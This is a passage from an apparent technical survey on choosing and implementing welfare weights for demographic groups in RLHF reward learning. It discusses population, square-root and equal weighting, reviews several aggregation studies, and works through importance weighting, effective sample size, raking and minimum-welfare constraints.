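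*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) proposes two objectives that differ on this test. In its setting, groups care to different degrees about shared qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each group has a target, the set of score combinations that would satisfy it. The consensus objective moves the model as close as possible to the region where all the targets overlap. A duplicate group has the same target as the original, so adding it doesn't change the overlap.

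Their other objective combines the squared distances between the model's scores and each group's target, using a weight for every group, so a duplicate group adds weight unless the developer adjusts for it. Xiong and Singh treat these weights as inputs and don't say how to choose them. Their bound on the algorithm's error grows as the smallest weight shrinks, which makes equal weights the safest choice for learning. But the bound only concerns how hard the objective is to optimise and has no bearing on how much each group should count.

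### Square-root and other intermediate weights

Some rules give larger groups more weight than smaller ones, but less weight per member, which is called degressive proportionality. Merlin (2013) describes the American Electoral College as giving each state roughly a fixed number of votes plus a number proportional to its population. Another rule, from Lionel Penrose's 1946 work on voting power, gives each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population.

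| Rule | Weights for A, B, C | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | **1.33** | Z |
| Half equal, half by population | 47%, 32%, 22% | 0.93 | 0.63 | **1.22** | Z |
| Square root of population | 47%, 33%, 19% | 0.95 | 0.67 | **1.19** | Z |
| Population | 60%, 30%, 10% | **1.20** | 0.60 | 1.10 | X |

If the developer mixes equal and population weights, X wins only while the equal part is below about 13%.

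Barberà and Jackson ask which weights would maximise total utility in a union where each country has one representative who votes yes or no. The vote alone doesn't show how many citizens agree with it, so the best weight is the expected surplus, which is the number of citizens who agree with the representative minus the number who disagree, averaged over the occasions when the representative votes that way. If 62% of a country favours a proposal and 38% opposes it, the surplus is 24% of the population.

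Their smallest example has two countries with one citizen each and a third with three citizens. Each person's opinion is an independent coin toss, and each person gains one unit if they get their way and loses one if they don't. The third country splits 2–1 three-quarters of the time and 3–0 the rest, so its expected surplus is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries then outvote the third, which is the same as giving each country one vote. Total expected utility is 1.75, compared with 1.5 under weights proportional to population, which would let the third country decide everything. Equal votes can therefore be the utilitarian choice even when sizes differ by a factor of three. Equal votes are no longer best once the third country has seven citizens, because its expected surplus is then about 2.2, more than the other two combined.

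To cover larger populations, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of people who always agree. Opinions are independent between blocks, and the representative follows the majority. With many blocks, the expected surplus is about 0.8 × (people per block) × √(number of blocks). The best weights depend on how the blocks of a large country differ from those of a small one. The table uses this formula to compare two groups, one six times as large as the other, like A and C.

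| Weights that maximise total utility | Weight of the larger group, relative to the smaller | Blocks in the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 6 times | The same number, each 6 times as large |
| Square root | 2.4 times | 6 times as many, each the same size |
| Equal | The same | 36 times as many, each one-sixth the size |

Barberà and Jackson derive the results for population and square-root weights, and the last row extends their formula. That row is the least plausible of the three because it requires people in larger groups to agree with fewer of their group's other members. Degressive rules between the square root and population suit cases where larger groups have more blocks but not in proportion to their size.

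Barberà and Jackson found that square-root weights, with blocks of a million people, explained 96% of the variation in the voting weights that European governments agreed on in the Nice Treaty of 2000, while weights proportional to population explained 81%. The weights the governments negotiated need not be the ones that maximise utility. Barberà and Jackson suspect that the best weights for the European Union lie between the two rules.

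These results don't carry over directly to reward learning, because a group reward contains more information than a yes or no vote. For example, suppose a group of 100 people splits 55 to 45 in favor of a reply, and all 9 people in another group oppose it. With utilities of +1 for and −1 against, the group averages are 0.1 and −1. Population weights give 100 × 0.1 − 9 × 1 = +1 and accept the reply, which is correct because 55 people favor it and 54 oppose it. Square-root weights give 10 × 0.1 − 3 × 1 = −2 and reject it. The larger group's average is already small because its members disagree, so weighting by the square root of its size discounts it a second time.

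Square-root weights make more sense if the developer has already discarded the size of each group's average rewards. Variance normalisation does this, because it makes a divided group's rewards as large as a united group's. To recover total utility, the developer would have to multiply each group's population by the original size of its average rewards. If members' tastes are independent, that size is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so the product is proportional to the square root of the population.

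But people's tastes within a large group aren't independent. If they were, a country of 60 million people would split within about a hundredth of a percentage point of 50–50 on almost every question, and opinion surveys find much wider splits. Treating the country as blocks of a million people who share an opinion is closer to reality, and would typically put the split about 6 points from even. The theory also assumes that different groups' opinions are independent, but groups of raters agree on many comparisons. Barberà and Jackson note that when opinions are correlated, the best rule is no longer a set of fixed weights.

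One part of the analysis does apply to raters. A large country whose representative ignores its citizens' wishes when voting should get less weight than a smaller country whose representative is responsive. Raters represent their groups in a similar way. If a group's only raters are students living abroad, their rewards are weaker evidence of what the group wants, and a utilitarian should be less willing to rely on them. This conflicts with the aim of protecting small groups, which may well have the least representative raters. Recruiting more representative raters would satisfy both aims.

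### Experiments with the equal average

Two recent studies train models on the equal average of group rewards. Both use federated learning, in which each group keeps its data and sends only results to a central server. Their group rewards come from a predictor that *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained on opinion surveys. Given a few examples of how a group answered other questions, it predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question.

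*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) compares ways of combining groups' rewards. The study used 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and treated each country as one group. The researchers trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, either to predict how a typical group's answers would divide among the options or to rank the options by popularity. Each country's reward measured how well the model's output matched a predictor's estimate for that country. A server then combined the rewards by taking their equal average, their minimum, their maximum or an adaptive combination that gives more weight to countries for which the model has done badly so far.

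The table shows results on the ranking task. Each row uses a different training reward, and each cell gives the average score across countries, then the score of the worst-served country. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give credit for every option in the right position, with more credit for the top places.

| Training reward | Equal average | Minimum | Maximum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
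| Rank correlation | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Exact match | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

With the position score, the equal average had the highest score for the worst-off country, 0.47. According to the paper's text, the adaptive method had the highest worst-group score, 0.61, but in the table 0.61 is that method's average. The minimum never had the best worst-group score, while the maximum, which follows whichever country likes an answer most, had the best or joint best in two of the three rows. The weights don't easily explain that pattern, so much of it is probably variation between training runs.

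The adaptive method was often the same as the equal average, because it switches to equal weights whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9. The index equals 1 when all countries get the same reward. In the prediction task, it was already 0.98 and 0.97 on two of the measures before reward training began. The two methods' results on this task are largely identical when the reward is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two sets of probabilities match. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew questions may be relatively easy for countries to agree on.

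The later study, by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raises the threshold to 0.99, so the adaptive weights stay active for longer. APPA keeps a running average h_g of each group's past rewards and sets

α_g ∝ e^((1 − h_g) / 0.1).

A group whose running average is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times as much weight. The server combines the rewards with a formula that, for many groups, comes close to an average weighted by α_g. APPA therefore behaves much like the weighted sum, but its weights change during training.

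The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on the Pew questions and on OpinionQA. The next table gives the results for countries in the same format. The scores for predicting answers measure how similar two sets of probabilities are.

| Task | Model | Equal average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
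| Predicting answers | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Predicting answers | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Ranking options | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking options | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking options | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over the equal average, from 0.359 to 0.461 in Gemma's ranking of options. For predicting answers, the gain was about 4% with Gemma and Llama. On OpinionQA, where the groups are American demographic categories, the gain was between 2% and 10% in five of the six tests. In the sixth, Qwen's predictions, the minimum had a higher average score (0.82) than APPA (0.78).

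APPA also beat the equal average on the average score in all six rows of the table, which is surprising because the equal average is meant to maximise that score. If training had worked perfectly, no other weights could have done better on the training questions, so at least part of APPA's lead probably reflects how well training went. In Qwen's predictions, the model trained with the equal average scored slightly lower than the model it started from (0.726 against 0.730).

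The fairness figures may also be unreliable. On the task of predicting countries' answers, the equal average's fairness index is almost exactly 0.03 below the minimum's on nearly every measure for all three models. Separate training runs wouldn't normally differ by such a constant amount.

Both studies compare the equal average with rules that favour badly served groups, but neither compares it with weighting groups by population, which would count people equally. Each group is a country with a known population, so the researchers could run that comparison without collecting new data.

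### Whether the equal average favours majorities

Srewa and colleagues give every country the same weight regardless of population, so an Australian has about 50 times the weight of an Indian. They write that simple averaging tends to favour majority groups, but that claim better fits averages weighted by data volume. One of the papers they cite for it is *MaxMin-RLHF*, whose result concerns pooled data.

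Three other features of the setup could produce a majority bias. Training starts from a model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on the most common answer across all groups. The predictor used to compute the rewards learned from each group in proportion to the size of its dataset, so data volume affects the rewards before they are averaged equally. And if most of the countries on the list hold similar views, those views dominate the average even with equal weights.

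The starting model doesn't seem to be the main cause. In all three models' rankings, the gap between the average country and the worst-served one was about 0.01 before reward training. After training on the equal average, it was 0.11 for Gemma and Llama and 0.06 for Qwen. The score of Llama's worst-served country fell from 0.450 to 0.417, while the average rose from 0.461 to 0.526. After training on the minimum, the gap was at most 0.055. This pattern would be expected if a few countries have unusual opinions and training on the equal average improves results for the others at their expense. In the prediction task, however, the equal average and the minimum left almost identical gaps, so that task provides no evidence that averaging caused the gaps.

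The predictor's training could hide a bias as well as cause one, because the researchers score the model against the predictor's estimates, not the countries' actual answers. If the estimates for a country with little data lean towards the views of countries with more, a model that ignores the first country's real views could still score well. In the original test of the predictor, weighting by data volume gave almost the same fairness index as a centralised version trained on each group in turn. But the two versions also differed in other ways, and the test measured the predictor's accuracy, not the effect on a model trained with it.

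On OpinionQA, the list of groups favours majorities because the categories overlap. Someone who is male, white, Protestant, conservative and Southern counts in five groups. Suppose 20% of the population belongs to an ethnic minority. If the only groups are the two ethnic groups, equal weighting gives the minority 50% of the weight. If the developer adds four more characteristics with two categories each, and the minority makes up 20% of every category, its total weight falls to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 26%. Each further characteristic of this kind brings the minority's weight closer to its 20% share of the population, even though all the groups still have the same weight.

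## Putting chosen weights into training

A developer can put chosen welfare weights, whether based on population or another rule, into training by recruiting raters so that each group supplies the right share of comparisons. If the data already exist, the developer can weight each comparison in the loss, or duplicate and discard comparisons until the shares are right. These methods all change the training weights of a single pooled model. Fitting a separate reward model to each group and adding their weighted outputs is the only method here that computes the weighted sum itself.

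### Weighting, copying and discarding comparisons

To weight the loss, the developer multiplies each comparison from group g by its target share divided by its data share:

v_g = w_g / (N_g / N).

If ℓᵢ is the loss on comparison i and g(i) is the group of the rater who made it, the weighted loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ v_g(i) · ℓᵢ = Σ_g (N_g / N) · v_g · L_g(r) = Σ_g w_g · L_g(r).

The data shares cancel, so each group's training weight equals its welfare weight. Pollsters call this correction post-stratification, and machine learning researchers usually call it importance weighting. For example, if young people make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a poll's respondents, each young respondent's answer counts double.

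In the three-group example, the weights that reach population shares are 3 for A, 0.43 for B and 1 for C.

Copying each group's comparisons in the same ratio as the weights gives the same loss. The smallest whole numbers that work exactly are 21 copies of each of A's comparisons, 3 of each of B's and 7 of each of C's. This turns 10,000 comparisons into 70,000 rows and makes each pass over the data seven times as long. Resampling avoids the extra length by drawing comparisons at random during training, with each of A's seven times as likely to be drawn as each of B's. The developer can also get the population mix without weights by discarding data, keeping all of A's comparisons, 1,000 of B's and 333 of C's.

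### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make estimates noisier, because a few comparisons do most of the work. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual formula for the loss:

n_eff = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ².

The result is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision. For the population weights, the sum of the weights is 10,000 and the sum of their squares is 2,000 × 9 + 7,000 × 0.18 + 1,000 × 1, or about 20,290. The effective sample size is therefore about 4,930, or 49% of the actual sample size, and standard errors are about 1.4 times as large as with 10,000 equally weighted comparisons.

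| Method | Comparisons from A, B, C | Rows in training | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit in population shares | 6,000, 3,000, 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight the loss | 2,000, 7,000, 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,930 |
| Copy comparisons | 2,000, 7,000, 1,000 | 70,000 | 4,930 |
| Discard the excess | 2,000, 1,000, 333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

The loss of precision is usually worth accepting when the groups differ as much as they do here. Population weights change the predicted win rate of X over Y from 31% to 61%. With 10,000 comparisons between X and Y, weighting would raise the standard error only from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

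In terms of group weights, Kish's formula is n_eff = 1 / Σ_g (w_g² / N_g), which shows where more data would help. A's term makes up 89% of the sum, so the shortage of comparisons from A causes nearly all of the lost precision. Another 1,000 comparisons from A would raise the effective sample from 4,930 to 7,000, while another 1,000 from B would add about 40.

The formula treats comparisons as independent, but they aren't when each rater makes dozens or hundreds. One rater's choices tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the formula gives and depends more on the number of raters. In the example, A's comparisons come from 40 people, so a weight of 3 also triples the influence of any preferences peculiar to those 40.

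Pollsters often trim large weights to limit this noise. If the developer capped A's weight at 2, the effective sample size would rise to about 62% of the actual sample size. But the training weights would become 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and reply Z would overtake X in the weighted sum, changing the model's answer.

### Weighting on several characteristics

Post-stratification requires the population share of every group. When groups combine several characteristics, such as age and education, the developer may know the shares for each characteristic but not for the combinations. The standard solution is raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population shares for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them match.

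Suppose 60 of 100 raters are under 40, 60 have a degree, and 40 are in both groups, while 45% of the population is under 40 and 35% has a degree. Raking first multiplies the younger raters' weights by 0.75 and the older raters' by 1.375. The weighted ages now match the population, but people with degrees hold 57.5% of the total weight, so raking next scales their weights down and everyone else's up. That puts the ages slightly off again, but after a few more rounds both age and education match.

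| Raters | Number | Final weight for each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 40 | 0.49 | 19.6% |
| Under 40, no degree | 20 | 1.27 | 25.4% |
| 40 or over, degree | 20 | 0.77 | 15.4% |
| 40 or over, no degree | 20 | 1.98 | 39.6% |

Raking matches the totals for age and education but keeps the sample's relationship between them. Here the younger raters' odds of having a degree are twice the older raters', both before and after raking. If the true ratio is different, some of the four groups have the wrong weight. Sana and colleagues' panel has the same limitation.

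### A test of replication

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested post-stratification by copying training instances. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, divides each group's population share by its share of the annotators, multiplies all the weights by a constant and rounds them to get the number of copies of each group's instances. Without the constant, B's weight of 0.43 in the three-group example would round to zero.

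The researchers used 3,000 English tweets, each judged by 15 people for offensiveness and hate speech, and drew 12 judgements per tweet. From these they simulated a population split equally between two types of annotator. One type was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same margin, which ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, on four versions of the data.

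| Dataset | Judgements per tweet from the less sensitive type | From the more sensitive type |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted by copying | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The researchers measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of the original annotators who called it offensive. The skewed datasets produced larger gaps, which grew as the two types moved apart. After copying, the gap stayed close to the gap for the representative data and didn't grow.

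The F1 score, which combines the share of offensive tweets the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was similar for all four datasets. This is because using two less sensitive judgements for every more sensitive one lowers the average by a third of the margin, which is 10 points at most. That changes the verdict only on tweets that between 50% and 60% of the population would call offensive.

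Such an error could matter more in RLHF, because the second stage uses the size of reward differences as well as their sign. If the pooled prediction that one reply is preferred to another drops from 50% to 40%, the fitted reward difference goes from 0 to −0.41. With β = 0.1, that makes the first reply about 58 times less likely relative to the second.

For hate speech, which annotators reported in only 16.7% of judgements, copying didn't improve calibration or accuracy. At middling margins, the model trained on representative data had a larger calibration gap than the others. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of positive labels and to the design of the simulation, in which the less sensitive type's probability is often zero. They saw signs of improvement for hate speech too on tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had flagged.

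This is encouraging evidence for reward models, but it is limited because Eckman and colleagues trained a classifier, simulated annotators who differed only by type, and drew each dataset once. They point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used are related to the judgements, and that annotators sometimes misreport their characteristics. Demographic weights would probably have changed little in the comment-moderation study by Lerner and colleagues, where a group's own model usually predicted its answers no better than other groups' models did.

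### Why weights can lose their force

The weighted loss balances the groups' preferences against each other, but a large reward model may not have to trade them off. If each pair of replies appears only once in the data, a flexible enough model can fit both A's and B's comparisons, as it can when the groups rate different prompts. Once the model fits a comparison, weighting it by 3 instead of 0.43 has no effect.

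A simple case shows the weights fading. Suppose the model can adjust the reward difference m for each comparison without affecting the others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, increases m at the rate v · σ(−m), where v is the comparison's weight. If m starts at zero, then after training time t

m + e^m = v · t + 1.

| Training time | Reward difference, A's comparisons (weight 3) | Reward difference, B's comparisons (weight 0.43) | Ratio |
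|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.20 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5.69 | 3.69 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.31 | 8.36 | 1.2 |

The weights matter a great deal early in training but less later, when the gap between the two rewards stays close to ln 7, or about 1.9, while both rewards keep growing. Similarly, with enough training, the coefficients of a linear reward model that can fit all its data point in the same direction whatever positive weights the developer chose. How the model then scores responses to a new prompt depends on which distinct comparisons it was trained on, and these included 7,000 from B and only 2,000 from A. Copying a comparison 21 times has the same weakness, since a model that fits one copy fits them all.

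Developers can reduce the problem by stopping training early or penalising large rewards. They can also have several people rate each pair of replies. When raters disagree about a pair, no reward function can match all their choices, so the pooled model settles on the weighted average and the weights still affect the result. The Community Alignment dataset has this overlap between raters, but HH and PRISM don't. Discarding B's excess comparisons also works because it changes the number of distinct comparisons, but it reduces precision.

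It is unclear how much this matters for real reward models, since developers often train them for only one or a few passes over the data. Driss and colleagues' learned weights improved predictions on unseen comparisons, but Sana and colleagues got better results from a small matched panel than from weighting everyone's comparisons. The second result is consistent with weights losing their effect, but it may have other causes.

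### Weighting by inverse group size

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares importance weighting with a worst-group objective. The importance weights are the inverse of each group's number of comparisons, with the aim of weighting groups equally regardless of population. The paper's own method starts from the same correction for size, then raises a group's weight whenever the model's loss on that group's comparisons is high. These increases compound, so a group with a persistently high loss comes to dominate the training updates.

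The experiment used two artificial groups, eight possible replies and 300 comparisons, with results averaged over 20 runs. The researchers measured the loss of the worse-served group and how much reward that group missed by getting the model's choice instead of its own favourite.

- When the groups differed only in size, importance weighting came closest to the worst-group method, though it still trailed.
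- When the groups were the same size but had different patterns of replies, importance weighting was identical to unweighted training, since every weight was the same. Both did worse than the worst-group method.
- When the groups differed in both respects, importance weighting trailed the worst-group method by a wide margin.

The results show that correcting for group size doesn't equalise how well the model serves the groups. The researchers scored every method on the group it served worst, which is what their own method optimises, so the results don't show that importance weighting is a poor way to maximise a weighted sum. The reward features also depended on which group was asking, so the model could give the groups different replies. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would face a harder conflict between their preferences.

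A test on survey data suggests that a group's size can be a poor guide to whether it needs extra weight. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from five countries, with between 309 comparisons for China and 712 for Japan. Their method gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups, on which the model initially did worst. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by inverse size would have given its comparisons the smallest weight. On this dataset, the researchers compared their method only with unweighted training, and it improved the results for the worst-served country.

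Weights that follow the loss also have a weakness, because a high loss doesn't always mean the model is serving a group badly. If a group picks between two replies at random, with equal odds, no reward model can get the group's average loss below 0.69. For a group that picks one reply 88% of the time, the minimum is 0.37. A worst-group objective can therefore keep giving weight to a group because its answers are noisy, even though training can't reduce the loss that the noise causes.

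### Groups with very little data

Giving a small group's comparisons more weight amplifies their errors as well as their signal. Suppose 60% of a group prefers formal replies to casual ones, but the dataset has only 20 comparisons from the group on this question. There is about a 13% chance that most of the 20 favour casual replies and a 12% chance of a tie. Giving the group ten times the weight doesn't make its comparisons any more likely to reflect what most of the group prefers.

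Fitting a separate reward model to each group can also fail a minority that supplies little data. *MaxMin-RLHF* fits these models and then maximises the lowest group's reward, which is meant to protect the minority. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) reran its small film-review experiment, in which one group prefers positive text and the other short text, and varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and the two groups came near parity only when that share was about 20%.

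Mukherjee and colleagues propose to learn part of each reward function from everyone. Let φ(x, y) be a list of d numbers that describes a reply to a prompt. A separate model for each group needs d coefficients per group. Their model instead sets

r_g(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_g,

where B is a table with d rows and K columns, shared by all groups, and w_g is a list of K mixing weights for group g. (These aren't welfare weights.) Each column of B represents a quality that people may care about, such as brevity, and w_g records how much the group cares about each one. If d is 1,000 and K is 16, a small group's data have to determine 16 numbers instead of 1,000. Park and colleagues' model of individual raters uses the same idea.

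The table gives the minority's average score in two tests with simulated groups, measured by the reward function the researchers assigned to the minority. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. In the school mathematics test, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted answers that ask guiding questions. A model trained directly on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

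| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority had little data. In the mathematics test, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data, as expected if the shared features leave out something that only the minority wants. But separate models also scored higher at 1% than at 5%, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs. Neither approach came close to the model trained on the true rewards.

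The theory offers less support than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for every group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't hold for a group with almost no comparisons, because only the group's own choices show how much it cares about each quality, even though other people's data can show which qualities matter in general. Their proof that shared features beat separate models also assumes that every reward function the model might learn separates the replies to some prompt by a minimum amount. Their definition allows a reward function that is zero everywhere, which breaks that assumption.

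Both methods in the experiments maximised the reward of the worst-served group. A developer could use shared features to estimate each group's reward and then sum the rewards with any welfare weights, but this study didn't test that. The majority supplies most of the data that determine the shared features, so those features may never include a taste found only in a small group.

### Correct training weights, wrong sum

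Even with plenty of data and weights that keep their force, a pooled model whose training weights equal the welfare weights may not maximise the weighted sum. It still averages choice probabilities instead of rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues show what this means for welfare by asking how average utility would change if training gave slightly more weight to one source, meaning one rater's judgement on one question. Under their assumption that utilities are linear in fixed features, the effect is

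effect = (p_rater − p_model) · s.

Here p_rater is the chance that the rater picks the first reply, p_model is the trained model's prediction, and s is how much average utility rises as training pulls the model towards the first reply on that question. The effect is large when the rater disagrees with the model on a question that strongly affects welfare.

Ordinary fitting makes the average of these effects zero, weighted by each source's share of the training data. This follows from the balance condition that defines the pooled fit, so it holds for every mix of raters, including very bad ones. Utilitarian training, which chooses the mix that maximises average utility, also requires the effect of every source in the mix to be zero. Otherwise, the developer could raise average utility by moving weight from sources with negative effects to sources with positive ones.

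In the earlier 70/30 example, with training weights of exactly 70% and 30%, the model predicts that the first reply wins 51.7% of the time, and s equals the average reward difference, −0.5. The effect of a majority rater is (0.731 − 0.517) × (−0.5) = −0.107, and the effect of a minority rater is (0.018 − 0.517) × (−0.5) = +0.250. The weighted average, 0.7 × (−0.107) + 0.3 × 0.250, is zero, even though more weight for the minority would improve the outcome.

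How much more depends on what the developer wants from the pooled model.

| Aim for this pair of replies | Training weight the minority needs |
|---|---|
| Match its share of the population | 30% |
| Give the second reply the higher reward | more than 32.4% |
| Reproduce the average reward difference of −0.5 | 49.6% |
| Maximise average utility when the model picks each reply with its predicted probability | 100% |

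The last row uses Wojtowicz and colleagues' measure of welfare. In their setting, the deployed model chooses between two replies according to its learned probabilities, so giving the better reply a higher probability always increases welfare. In ordinary RLHF, a small β already makes the model choose the higher-reward reply almost every time, so the developer mainly needs the rewards to be in the right order.

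No single weight per group works for every question. If the minority preferred the second reply by 1 point instead of 4, reproducing the average reward difference would take a training weight of 28.6%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that varying the weights by rater and question can recover the weighted-average preferences for any choice of welfare weights. This is possible because an average of people's reward differences always lies between the smallest and the largest, and changing the mix of raters can place the pooled prediction anywhere in that range. If everyone has the same weight on every question, as in anonymous training, the fit can reproduce at most one set of preferences, however the developer chooses the questions.

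However, calculating those weights requires everyone's rewards, and a developer who has them can add them up directly. The result is therefore mostly useful for showing that tuning one weight per group is an indirect way to reach the weighted sum, and that fitting the rewards separately is more natural if the developer can put them on a common scale.

### Limits on harm as changes in weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that guaranteeing each person or group a minimum level of welfare is equivalent to changing the weights. The model that maximises average utility subject to these minimums also maximises a weighted sum of utilities that gives extra weight only to those whose minimum is binding.

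In the three-group example, requiring B to average at least 0.5 points made the model give X and Z half the time each. Raising B's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 and leaving the others unchanged gives X and Z equal weighted sums of 1.2, so that mixture is optimal. The extra 0.1 is also how many points the population average falls for each additional point guaranteed to B. A developer who finds it hard to justify a particular weight for a small group may find it easier to justify a minimum and calculate the weight from it.

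A limit can also apply to the harm that accommodating one person does to everyone else. People who reach this limit end up with less weight relative to the rest.

The researchers applied these ideas to the Community Alignment data, using 2,387 people who had each made at least 20 comparisons. They described every reply by 15 interpretable features and fitted a linear preference to each person's choices. They compared the model that maximises average utility, ordinary pooled training and the method that in effect follows a randomly chosen person. Under all three, some people were worse off than if the model had picked replies at random. Setting minimums for individual welfare removed those losses, but average welfare fell as the minimums rose. The fall came from accommodating a small number of people whose preferences conflicted strongly with everyone else's welfare.

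These results concern individuals, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the effect of one demographic group on another for future work. Their method extends to groups, since a group's average preference can replace a person's, and Community Alignment records its raters' age, gender and ethnicity.

The assumption that preferences are linear held up reasonably well. Adding squared terms to the features raised accuracy on unseen comparisons from 74.5% to 77.3%, but it made the predicted probabilities worse overall and helped only 1,079 of the 2,387 people. If preferences were actually quadratic, treating them as linear would have lost 4.0% of the achievable welfare, the largest loss among the study's four datasets.

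Measuring these effects is a bigger obstacle to using them in practice. The researchers split the comparisons randomly in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation helped or harmed every other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. With about 57 comparisons per person, a developer couldn't reliably tell whose comparisons deserved more weight. The theory is also exact only when training adjusts a linear layer on top of fixed features, and fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too.
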